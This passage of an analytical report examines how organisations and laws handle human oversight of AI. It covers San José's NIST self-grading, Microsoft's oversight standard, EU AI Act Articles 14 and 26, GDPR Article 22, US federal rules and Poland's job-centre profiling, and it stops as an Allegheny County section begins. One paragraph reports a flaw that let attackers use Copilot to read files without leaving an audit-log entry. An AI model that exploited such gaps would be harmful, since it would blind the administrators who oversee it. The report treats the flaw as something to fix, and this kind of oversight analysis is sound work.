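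The City graded itself on all 72 subcategories. A 1 meant it had taken no action yet, a 2 that it was setting something up, a 3 that the item was fully established and operational, and a 4 that the item was established and constantly improving. The averages were 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for Govern, 2.3 for Manage and 1.7 for Measure.

City staff graded their own work, but the low grades are fairly credible because staff trying to make the city look good would be unlikely to choose 1.7. The scale is a bigger problem, because the grade depends on whether a procedure operates and not on what it achieves. An oversight procedure that staff follow every day could earn a 3 without catching a single error.

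San José reported only the averages, which are of little use for judging human oversight. Map has 18 subcategories, so raising MAP 3.5 from the lowest grade to the highest would have increased the Map average by less than 0.2. The gaps that the City described in words are more informative, and several of them concern oversight:

- It had no formal citywide AI policy that set out roles and responsibilities, which is the subject of GOVERN 2.1 and GOVERN 3.2.
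- Staff needed general education about AI and training in the City's own practices.
- People who used the systems had no formal mechanism for giving feedback or raising concerns.
- The City lacked comprehensive procedures for documenting errors, for detecting a gradual decline in performance and for decommissioning systems.

The City attributed its low Measure score partly to buying most of its systems, since many of the subcategories concern technical development. This explanation is fair for items such as explaining a model but less convincing for oversight. A city can test whether staff notice a system's mistakes without access to the model, using some outputs with known answers and an hour of the staff's time. The buyer is better placed than the supplier to run this test because the overseers work for the buyer.

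San José then acted on much of its list. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect on 28 June 2024. According to AGORA's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, it defines governance roles and requires an AI review, technical documentation and immediate reporting of harmful incidents. Staff who break the rules may face discipline. Under the City's chain of authority, the Chief Information Officer approves AI policies proposed by the digital privacy officer, the City Attorney's office reviews them, and the City Council has the final say. This is oversight in the sense NIST uses for boards and senior managers, because it governs policies and does not specify when a clerk should reject an output.

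The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024), completed in July of that year, draws on the AI RMF and on NIST's guide to computer security incidents. Its phases run from preparation and detection to containment, recovery and review. The plan is real progress on MANAGE 2.4, because containing an incident may well mean switching a system off. Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025) describes a set of templates that other public agencies can use to define roles, review AI systems and assess their impact.

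The City of San José's plan to collect user feedback shows how a measure can look better on paper than in practice. In 2023, the City planned to gather more feedback through channels such as the form on which staff record their use of generative AI. City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) later clarified that employees need to report each type of use only once, and that the purpose is to help the City understand the value of the technology. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but an employee who finds a serious error weeks after filling in the form has no reason to return to it, so the City would have to collect information about errors in some other way. To evaluate systems in use, the 2023 plan proposed only to explore a partnership with a third party.

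In its comments to NIST, the City called the framework a great tool and a robust list, but found the process "overly tedious and time-consuming" and many items redundant. It said, for example, that MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 differ too subtly to matter in practice. This is odd, because MEASURE 1.1 is about choosing metrics for the most significant risks, and MEASURE 2.2 is about evaluations that involve human subjects, which could include a test of overseers. The City may have cited the wrong number, or its reviewers may have stopped noticing differences after dozens of similar items. In the second case, the framework's length may cause organisations to overlook the few items that matter most for oversight.

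### Microsoft's goal for human oversight and control

Microsoft asked more of its staff than San José did. In June 2022, it released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for its product teams (Microsoft, 2022). Goal A5 of the Standard, "Human oversight and control", applies to all of the company's AI systems and has seven steps.

In its guide to impact assessments, Microsoft (2022) describes HEROS, a fictional system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. The third column below applies Goal A5 to HEROS, using illustrative figures. Microsoft wrote the Standard seven months before NIST published AI RMF 1.0, so the last column compares the content of the two documents and is not an official mapping.

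| Step | What Microsoft asked teams to do | HEROS | Closest NIST outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5.1 | Identify who will troubleshoot, operate, oversee and control the system, and document their responsibilities | The bed manager on each shift; a contact in the IT department | GOVERN 2.1, GOVERN 3.2 |
| A5.2 | Identify what these people need in order to do so, including when and how to override the system and how to stay aware of automation bias | A note that the system learned from one hospital's data; instructions for changing a prediction | MAP 2.2, MAP 3.4 |
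| A5.3 | Design these elements, or give guidance to whoever will | An override button on the allocation screen | MANAGE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 |
| A5.4 | Define how to evaluate whether people can perform each function in realistic conditions, and with what metrics | A simulated shift in which ten predictions are badly wrong | MAP 3.5 |
| A5.5 | Set criteria for release | Bed managers correct at least eight of the ten | MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance |
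| A5.6 | Run the evaluation on a near-release version and document the results | They correct six | MAP 3.5, MEASURE 1.2 |
| A5.7 | If the system misses a criterion, agree on a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it | A second person reviews long predicted stays until the team has improved the screen | MANAGE 1.3 |

The steps are in a sensible order, because a team has to know who the overseers are before designing for them and decide what counts as success before seeing the results. A5.4 is the most important step because it requires the team to find out whether people can do the job in realistic conditions. Microsoft recommended assigning user researchers to design the evaluation. The hospital manager who gave a satisfactory answer to every oversight question in ALTAI could not have completed A5.4 without watching nurses work.

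Goal A5 still leaves a team considerable freedom. Microsoft did not set a minimum score, so a team could choose an easy one. A failed test does not automatically stop a release, but the team must consult the reviewers of its impact assessment about a plan. If the system is a Sensitive Use, Microsoft's category for systems with serious effects on people, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. How strict this is depends on how often the reviewers insist on a delay.

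Another weakness is that Goal A5 does not tell teams to determine how often they should repeat the evaluation after release. Microsoft gave that instruction for several other goals, including one on whether decision-makers can interpret a system's output, but oversight probably needs it more. Overseers tend to become less watchful as they get used to a system that is usually right, so they may perform best in the first week. Teams had to update their impact assessments at least once a year, but they could do that without a new test.

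Goal A5 also requires less of Microsoft when a third party is responsible for the oversight functions. Microsoft's teams then only have to give that party guidance on evaluating them. A hospital that bought HEROS would receive advice on how to test its bed managers but could ignore it. San José has a reason to leave this testing to the developer because the City did not build the system, and Microsoft has a reason to leave it to the customer because it does not employ the overseers.

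### How the Standard has changed

The company has since rebuilt the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and further requirements for particular cases such as AI agents. Microsoft now says it aligns its work with the four functions of the AI RMF, a much looser claim than alignment with particular subcategories. One new policy, on sensitive interactions, aims to prevent systems from behaving like people and to protect users from emotional entanglement, two of the dangers NIST listed in the Generative AI Profile.

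The most relevant addition is a chapter for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. It applies when Microsoft deploys an application that another company has developed, which puts it in the same position as San José. Teams provide guidance to the operators who monitor the system and intervene when necessary. There must also be a way to override or halt the system, and the people who supervise it must have appropriate training. As the report describes it, the chapter matches MANAGE 2.4 quite closely. The description does not mention evaluating whether operators can do these things in realistic conditions, which was the best part of the 2022 goal.

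Microsoft has also built some oversight into its products. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. With this exception, a user who began by telling the agent to answer all routine messages might never see an approval request.

The report gives more information about activity than about results. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 Sensitive Uses. These figures suggest that the review process is used in practice, but they do not show how many systems the reviewers delayed or changed, or how many overseers passed a test.

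In one of the report's own case studies, Microsoft's human resources department uses Copilot to summarise employees' questions and draft replies, while advisers remain responsible for reviewing and finalising each one. The department reported handling 20% more cases, and 72% of advisers use the tool each month. It did not report how often advisers corrected drafts or how many incorrect drafts they sent. The extra cases could come from faster drafting, less careful checking, or both. There is some reason to suspect less careful checking, since the report also cites Microsoft research in which people who used generative AI for a task reported less critical thinking.

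The report also describes a monitoring failure, found by outside researchers, that let attackers use Copilot to access files without leaving an entry in the audit log that Microsoft 365 administrators rely on. Microsoft fixed the fault, analysed more than 90 million security records and found no evidence of harm to customers. Even an administrator who read the log diligently would not have noticed anything wrong, so an evaluation of overseers should also cover the information they receive.

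### How many adopters have working procedures?

The evidence on adoption is much better for policies than for oversight in practice. San José and Microsoft are also unlikely to be typical, because both chose to write about what they do. Other public bodies have built the AI RMF into their paperwork. For example, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) gives state bodies a method for assessing generative AI that is meant to align with the framework. However, an assessment form does not show what employees do once a system is running.

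Industry surveys provide even weaker evidence. In Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), more than 75% of respondents who use responsible AI tools for risk management said the tools had helped with matters such as data privacy, customer experience and brand reputation. Microsoft sells tools of this kind, the figure covers only people who already use them, and an organisation can have a good reputation even if its overseers approve everything.

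Certification gives a buyer somewhat more assurance, because an outside body examines the organisation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the company holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. A certificate is evidence that a company has processes and follows them, but it does not show what share of errors reviewers catch.

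NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, bears more directly on the question. According to an unsigned online summary, *NIST AI 600-1*, the report maps gaps in six categories of monitoring and identifies human factors as the biggest blind spot. The summary does not explain how NIST reached this conclusion, so the finding deserves only moderate weight, but it fits the two detailed cases. San José gave itself its lowest grades for measurement, and Microsoft published figures on almost everything except how well people oversee its systems.

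A survey could ask adopters when they last tested their overseers on cases with known errors, and what the result was. Organisations that have only a policy would have no answer, so this would be a fairly easy way to identify them. A public auditor could also ask to see the test.

### Alignment without testing

The main criticism of the AI RMF is that it lets an organisation select its own outcomes and suggestions and then judge the result itself. The triage hospital could write a policy on roles, answer the four documentation questions for MAP 3.5, and truthfully announce that it follows the NIST framework, without anyone having checked whether the nurses catch mistakes. A patient or a buyer might reasonably take the announcement to mean that somebody had checked this.

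Such a claim may also do harm, and NIST was aware of this. Its references for GOVERN 3.2 include Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", her term for people who are blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. In the triage hospital, that would be the nurse. The references also include a paper by Ben Green on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms.

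The usual reply is that a flexible text can serve many sectors, and San José's experience supports this. The City found 72 items exhausting as a voluntary exercise, and it admitted giving virtually the same ratings and comments to items it considered redundant. Making every item compulsory for every system would probably have led to a lot of copied text. A flexible framework may also attract organisations that would have ignored a strict one, and San José wrote a policy and an incident plan after its review.

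However, the reply only justifies flexibility about how much oversight a system needs and what score is good enough. It does not explain why an organisation that relies on human oversight should be free to leave it untested. Microsoft's 2022 goal shows that a general text can require a test without prescribing the same one for everyone. The goal applied to every AI system the company made, from image generators to medical software, and let each team choose its metrics and thresholds, but teams had to carry out the evaluation when the overseers were Microsoft's responsibility.

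NIST cannot give orders to organisations as Microsoft can to its own staff. Small organisations may also lack the people to design a good evaluation, as San José's search for an outside partner suggests. But NIST could make the framework harder to misuse while keeping it voluntary. In the revision now under way, it could turn its advice on evaluating oversight before deployment into a separate outcome for high-stakes systems, and add a question about the results to the documentation for MAP 3.5. Organisations could still ignore both, but those with no results to show would find it harder to say that they had followed the framework on human oversight.

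## Human oversight as a legal duty: the EU AI Act and US federal agencies

ALTAI and the NIST Playbook are voluntary, but the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires human oversight of AI systems classified as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum gave federal agencies a similar but much shorter instruction. Both texts are binding, and both rely on words such as "appropriate", which the voluntary documents did not define.

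### From the guidelines to Article 14

*Recital 27* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the seven principles from the expert group's 2019 guidelines. It summarises the principle on oversight, under which AI should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and function in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. The recital calls the principles non-binding and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, and companies cannot be fined for departing from the recital.

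The binding rules are in Article 14, which covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26, which covers how the deployer uses it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

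Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do under any arrangement, without using the terms HITL, HOTL or HIC. In the guidelines, the option not to use a system in a particular situation belonged to HIC, which most people would associate with senior management. Article 14 moved some power down the organisation by requiring that the people assigned to oversight have that option. In the triage hospital, this means the nurse who has forty seconds for each patient.

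The Act also changed the expert group's compensation rule, which let extra testing make up for weaker oversight. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider cannot simply substitute extra testing. Testing may still reduce how much oversight is needed, because Article 14(2) gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The supplier of a very well-tested triage system could argue that the hospital needs only light oversight, but not that it needs none.

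### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Lawmakers did not prescribe particular features, so the features below are examples for the triage hospital. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

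First, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies. The supplier could build a screen that lists the groups of patients the software handles badly, such as small children, and shows an alert when the software suddenly ranks far fewer people as urgent than usual. The hospital would need someone on each shift to read the alerts. This should probably not be the triage nurse, who sees one patient at a time and so is unlikely to notice a trend.

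The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias. A supplier could design the software to show its priority only after the nurse has entered one, and the hospital could assign a trainer to test nurses on old cases with known errors and discuss the results with them. However, awareness is a low standard, because a nurse can know about automation bias and still defer to the software during a night shift. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

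Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. The software could show which vital signs led to a proposed priority of three, and how close the patient came to a two. Someone at the hospital would have to check that nurses read this display correctly. This is probably the easiest of the five abilities to test, because a display has a correct reading.

Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The supplier could make changing a priority as quick as confirming it, and allow changes after the patient has joined the queue. The hospital must then let nurses make these changes themselves. Nurses currently need a doctor's consent to raise a priority, so even if the supplier met all its obligations, they could not override the software alone.

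Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. When triage software stops, it should leave the current queue visible, since a blank screen would be unsafe, and hand over to manual triage. The hospital needs someone on every shift who is authorized to stop the software, and staff who can work without it. Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the system should not be able to override its own built-in constraints. This matters much more for AI agents that can act on other systems than for software that only proposes a number.

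### What the deployer has to provide

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This fills a gap in the 2019 guidelines, whose table of responsibilities included no role for the overseer.

"Authority" is the most useful word in the list because an inspector can check it quickly. If the nurse needs a doctor's consent to raise a priority, the hospital will struggle to show that the nurse has the authority to oversee the software. "Support" is less clear, since it could reasonably include enough time for each patient, but lawmakers did not say so. The hospital would probably defend the forty seconds by citing Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

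Many deployers seem to fall far short of this level of detail. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams asked to document oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows only who reports to whom, so a better file would contain each overseer's training record, a written statement of what they may do without permission, and the system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months if they control them.

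Lawmakers weakened the Act's broader training duty in July 2026. Article 4 had required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Outside the high-risk category, organisations now have less reason to check whether their training worked.

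### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the only part of the article that specifies how many people must check a system's output. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

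The two-person requirement has a limited scope. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip is therefore excluded, unless it also searches a criminal database for the same face. Cameras that read number plates are excluded because a plate is not biometric data, so a city that uses them to issue parking fines would not need two officers to check each one.

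How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two people work "separately". Suppose each checker misses one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the pair still misses one in five. Even checkers who never confer see the same match proposed by the same software, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

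Under Recital 73, it can be enough for the system to record the two people's separate verifications automatically in its logs, and one of the two may be the system's operator. An inspector could use the logs to confirm that two people approved a match, and might see from the timestamps that the second person took only three seconds, but would not learn whether either of them looked carefully.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can be among the most harmful, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception is not limited to urgent cases, although the argument for it is that an officer may have only moments before a suspect leaves the station. Even in urgent cases, that argument supports a quicker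 first response better than it supports dropping the second check.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most were due to take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

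| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The Act's oversight duties may never apply to older systems in the private sector. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the duties begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could use it for years without Article 14 applying. This gives companies a reason to buy early and to avoid redesigns, even those that would improve oversight.

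The transitional rule could also cause disputes about updates. The triage supplier retrains its software every year, and Article 111 does not specify whether retraining is a significant change in design. If it is not, a private hospital could keep using the system under the transitional rule even though the system's errors change every year.

### The standard that should make Article 14 checkable

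A provider needs an agreed method to prove that people can "effectively" oversee a system. EU product law usually supplies one through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may use another method but has to justify it.

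CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are preparing the draft standard relevant to Article 14, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that it was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. Its content was confidential. The standards bodies aimed to finish the whole programme in the last quarter of 2026, and had arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a practical guide to human oversight, which it plans to update as the standards develop.

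A standard of this kind could, for example, list the events a system must log, such as each override, along with its time and the person responsible. It could also set requirements for a stop control and describe how a provider should test the interface with people who resemble the future overseers. This would at least give a supplier and a hospital the same understanding of "oversight measures".

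The standard cannot sensibly set a single share of errors that every overseer must catch, because missing a heart attack has different consequences from ranking a CV badly. It also cannot give a nurse more time or authority, so the triage supplier could comply with every clause while the hospital still allowed the nurse forty seconds. The legal presumption covers only the requirements for the system itself, not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

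The checks could end up concentrating on paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into verification activities, most of them organised by the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines. It classes each activity as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. All seven activities for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and ensuring that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. Five of the seven activities for technical robustness and safety are tests.

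Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reference that others can extend and do not claim that it is exhaustive. They drew on established engineering methods for stress-testing software, but for oversight, an assessor who followed the mapping would confirm that the override exists and could finish without watching anyone use it on a wrong output. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 could avoid this by including at least one test with real overseers.

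The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was at the committee draft stage in April 2025, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. Such guidance does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law. It may be more useful to deployers, who have no harmonised standard for their own duties and must decide for themselves what training is "necessary".

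### A reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The provider owes human oversight because the system is high-risk, so that oversight cannot be grounds for reclassifying it. A company therefore cannot avoid these obligations by arguing that its software only advises a recruiter who makes the final choice.

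According to Bauer, having a human reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the draft. The draft's general rule is stricter. A provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", so even a reviewer with full power to overturn the output would not be enough.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, because the way staff use a listed system's output may help to show that the system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). A provider may exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment, unless the system profiles people. For example, software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer could count as preparatory, but software that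 produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case could not, because the European Commission considers that it plays a decisive role. The triage software stays in the high-risk class because it proposes a priority for each patient.

For systems that detect deviations in past decisions, the exemption requires "proper human review" before the system's findings can influence or replace the earlier assessment. The Commission says this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must cover both the system's result and what the original decision-maker considered. This is a fairly demanding standard for review, but the Commission wrote it for a narrow exemption, not for Article 14, so an overseer of an exempt system might have clearer instructions than the triage nurse.

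The provider makes the first assessment of its own system. If it claims an exemption, it must document that assessment and register the system. National market surveillance authorities can challenge the claim and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The European Commission states that the draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

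### Article 22 of the GDPR and the nominal human

Under data protection law, adding a person to a decision can reduce an organisation's duties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, cited in the 2019 guidelines, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply at all if a person is sufficiently involved in the original decision, so organisations have an incentive to put someone in the process even if that person does little.

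In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have in an automated process, which helps separate the two laws. In the first, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution, as when a lender's software waits for a clerk's approval. In the second, the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it, as when the software sends a refusal after ten minutes unless the clerk objects. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for the first role, whereas Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is the second, and that somebody must be prepared and able to intervene.

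They use the label "human-in-the-loop" (HITL) only where a decision cannot go out until a person acts. The definition in the 2019 guidelines is broader, and can also cover systems where a person is able to intervene but the decision goes out if they do nothing. An organisation that writes "human-in-the-loop" in its policy should therefore say which of the two it means.

Requiring a person to approve every automated decision can protect people less well than letting the software decide and giving staff the power to suspend it. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and has 100 hours of staff time to review them. If a clerk must approve every decision, each application gets 36 seconds, and the clerk will probably approve almost all of them. The lender could instead let the software decide and have staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 300 most doubtful cases and appeals. It would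 also need staff to monitor refusal rates and suspend the software if the rates changed unexpectedly. Most applicants would then never have a human decision-maker, but the people most likely to have been treated wrongly would get a proper review.

This argument is strong as long as the lender can identify the doubtful cases. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it will not flag the application, and an applicant who is unaware of the error will not appeal. Baum and Laux also note that periodically reviewing decisions after they take effect can improve only later ones. Article 22 protects each individual, and correcting the software later does little for someone already refused a mortgage. A lender could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of applications along with the doubtful cases, and by holding back refusals until the review is finished. The lender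 would still need to fit within one of the exceptions to Article 22.

Regulators have tried to stop organisations from relying on human review that exists in name only. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight of a decision must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Bauer attributes a very similar rule about powerless reviewers to the 2026 draft.

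The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the lender made the decision. A court therefore has to look at how much the score determined the outcome, even when a person makes the final decision.

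The ruling gives organisations a reason to collect override data. If a lender's staff depart from the score in 12% of cases and record their reasons, the lender has some evidence that the score does not determine the outcome. This is much harder to argue if staff never depart from the score. The override rate alone can mislead, so the lender would also need to know whether the overrides were correct.

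### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act, but the government can set rules for its own agencies. On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that helps decide who receives a federal benefit could qualify. As in the Commission's draft, a system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision.

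OMB's short instruction on oversight requires agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability that are "suitable" for high-impact uses. When practicable, the system must also have an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. For a benefits system, the fail-safe might be a rule that sends every proposed termination to a caseworker when the software loses access to current income data. An agency official looking for instructions would learn more from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lists five abilities that human overseers should have, than from OMB's requirement that oversight be "suitable".

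Other practices in the memorandum make up for some of this. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and train the people who operate it. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Review and appeal resemble the safeguards in the GDPR, and they give the agency information about errors its overseers missed.

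Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had implemented the practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. On paper, this is harsher than a fine because the agency loses the tool. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use by explaining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. The first ground is easy to defend where waiting for human approval could lead to deaths. The second is riskier because an agency with a large backlog could describe almost any slow review as an impediment. Article 14 has no comparable waiver, apart from the exception to the two-person check.

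Agencies report their AI uses in annual inventories and must publish summaries of their waivers. These records can show whether an agency waived the oversight practice. OMB did not include override rates or the number of errors overseers caught in its minimum practices, so an agency could report fully and honestly without a benefits claimant learning whether the caseworker ever disagrees with the software.

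### Who decides what "effective" means?

The AI Act requires providers to make "effective" oversight possible through "appropriate" tools and deployers to choose people with the "necessary" training, but defines none of these words. OMB did not define "suitable" either. The triage hospital could conclude that forty seconds is enough, and its supplier that a warning in the manual about automation bias is appropriate. Each would be judging its own work, as organisations already do under the voluntary frameworks.

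Still, law often relies on general terms. Drivers and surgeons must take reasonable care, and courts have given that phrase a fairly precise meaning over many cases without a statute listing every mistake. Fixed numbers would also become outdated. Standards bodies can revise a method more easily than a legislature can amend an act, and the Commission can explain the terms with examples. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

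This reply is right about the method but too optimistic about the timing. The SCHUFA ruling came five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. At the same pace, the first major ruling on Article 14 would arrive in about 2033. It might take longer, because the SCHUFA case began with a person who had been refused a loan and could rely on an individual right. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but Article 14 itself sets requirements for a product and does not give patients a right to a competent overseer.

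Bauer raises the more basic objection that Article 14 concerns an ability, which a regulator can verify no better than a customer can. The regulator sees only that the deployer followed a procedure by assigning somebody and training them. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that providers can certify the ability credibly only by promising to pay if oversight fails. The observation about procedure fits the organisational charts and the seven controls without a test. But the conclusion goes too far, because an authority could ask the hospital to test its nurses on cases with known errors. The authority would then have to decide how many errors the nurses should catch, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives a figure.

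## Overriding recommendations in public services: Poland and Allegheny County

The EU guidelines, the AI RMF and Article 14 of the AI Act all call in some form for a person who can overrule an AI system. Two public services had already given their staff this power. In Poland, from 2014, job centre clerks could change the category that software proposed for an unemployed person, but they almost never did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2016, child-welfare staff could depart from a risk score, and they often did. Because both schemes began before the frameworks existed, they can't show whether following the frameworks improves oversight, but they do show how busy staff may use the power to override.

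### Poland: a power that clerks seldom used

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system for distributing help to unemployed people, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, places the scheme in the context of the global financial crisis, when job centres were trying to become more efficient, partly by giving more individual advice.

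Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people* explains that the software used 24 questions to rate a person's "distance from the labour market" and their readiness to enter or return to it. The software then placed the person in one of three categories, which determined what the job centre could offer them, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship. About a third of unemployed people fell into the category for those who supposedly lacked "employment potential". According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, this excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

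The clerk was therefore the main safeguard. Suppose a mother said she could not work full time because she had no childcare, and the software put her in the lowest category. If she mentioned that a nursery place would be free next month, the clerk could move her to a category that included training.

Clerks changed the category in fewer than one case in 100, according to official figures. They had little time for each person and little guidance on when a change was justified, and some feared having to defend changes to their superiors. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately, so it is unclear how much each mattered. It is hard to believe that 24 questions produced the right category more than 99% of the time, though the low rate alone does not prove that clerks missed errors.

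The scheme's secrecy made errors harder to find. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the ministry did not disclose the scoring rules or consult other public bodies and civil society about them. A person in the wrong category could not easily tell the clerk which answer had put them there. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital rights group, criticised this lack of transparency and argued that the default criteria led to discrimination. Mazur later compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to implement and found discrepancies that suggested political decisions as well as technical adaptation. A clerk who knew the law well could therefore still have misunderstood the score.

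Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the profiling as ineffective. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set the essential rules on the scheme's use of personal data. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The ruling was about who may make the rules, so it did not settle whether clerks with more time and support would have corrected the scores.

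### Allegheny County: how staff use the score

When somebody reports suspected neglect to Allegheny County, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. They must investigate every report of abuse as defined in state law. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help with the discretionary decisions. It calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records about the people named in a report, such as earlier child-welfare cases and time in jail.

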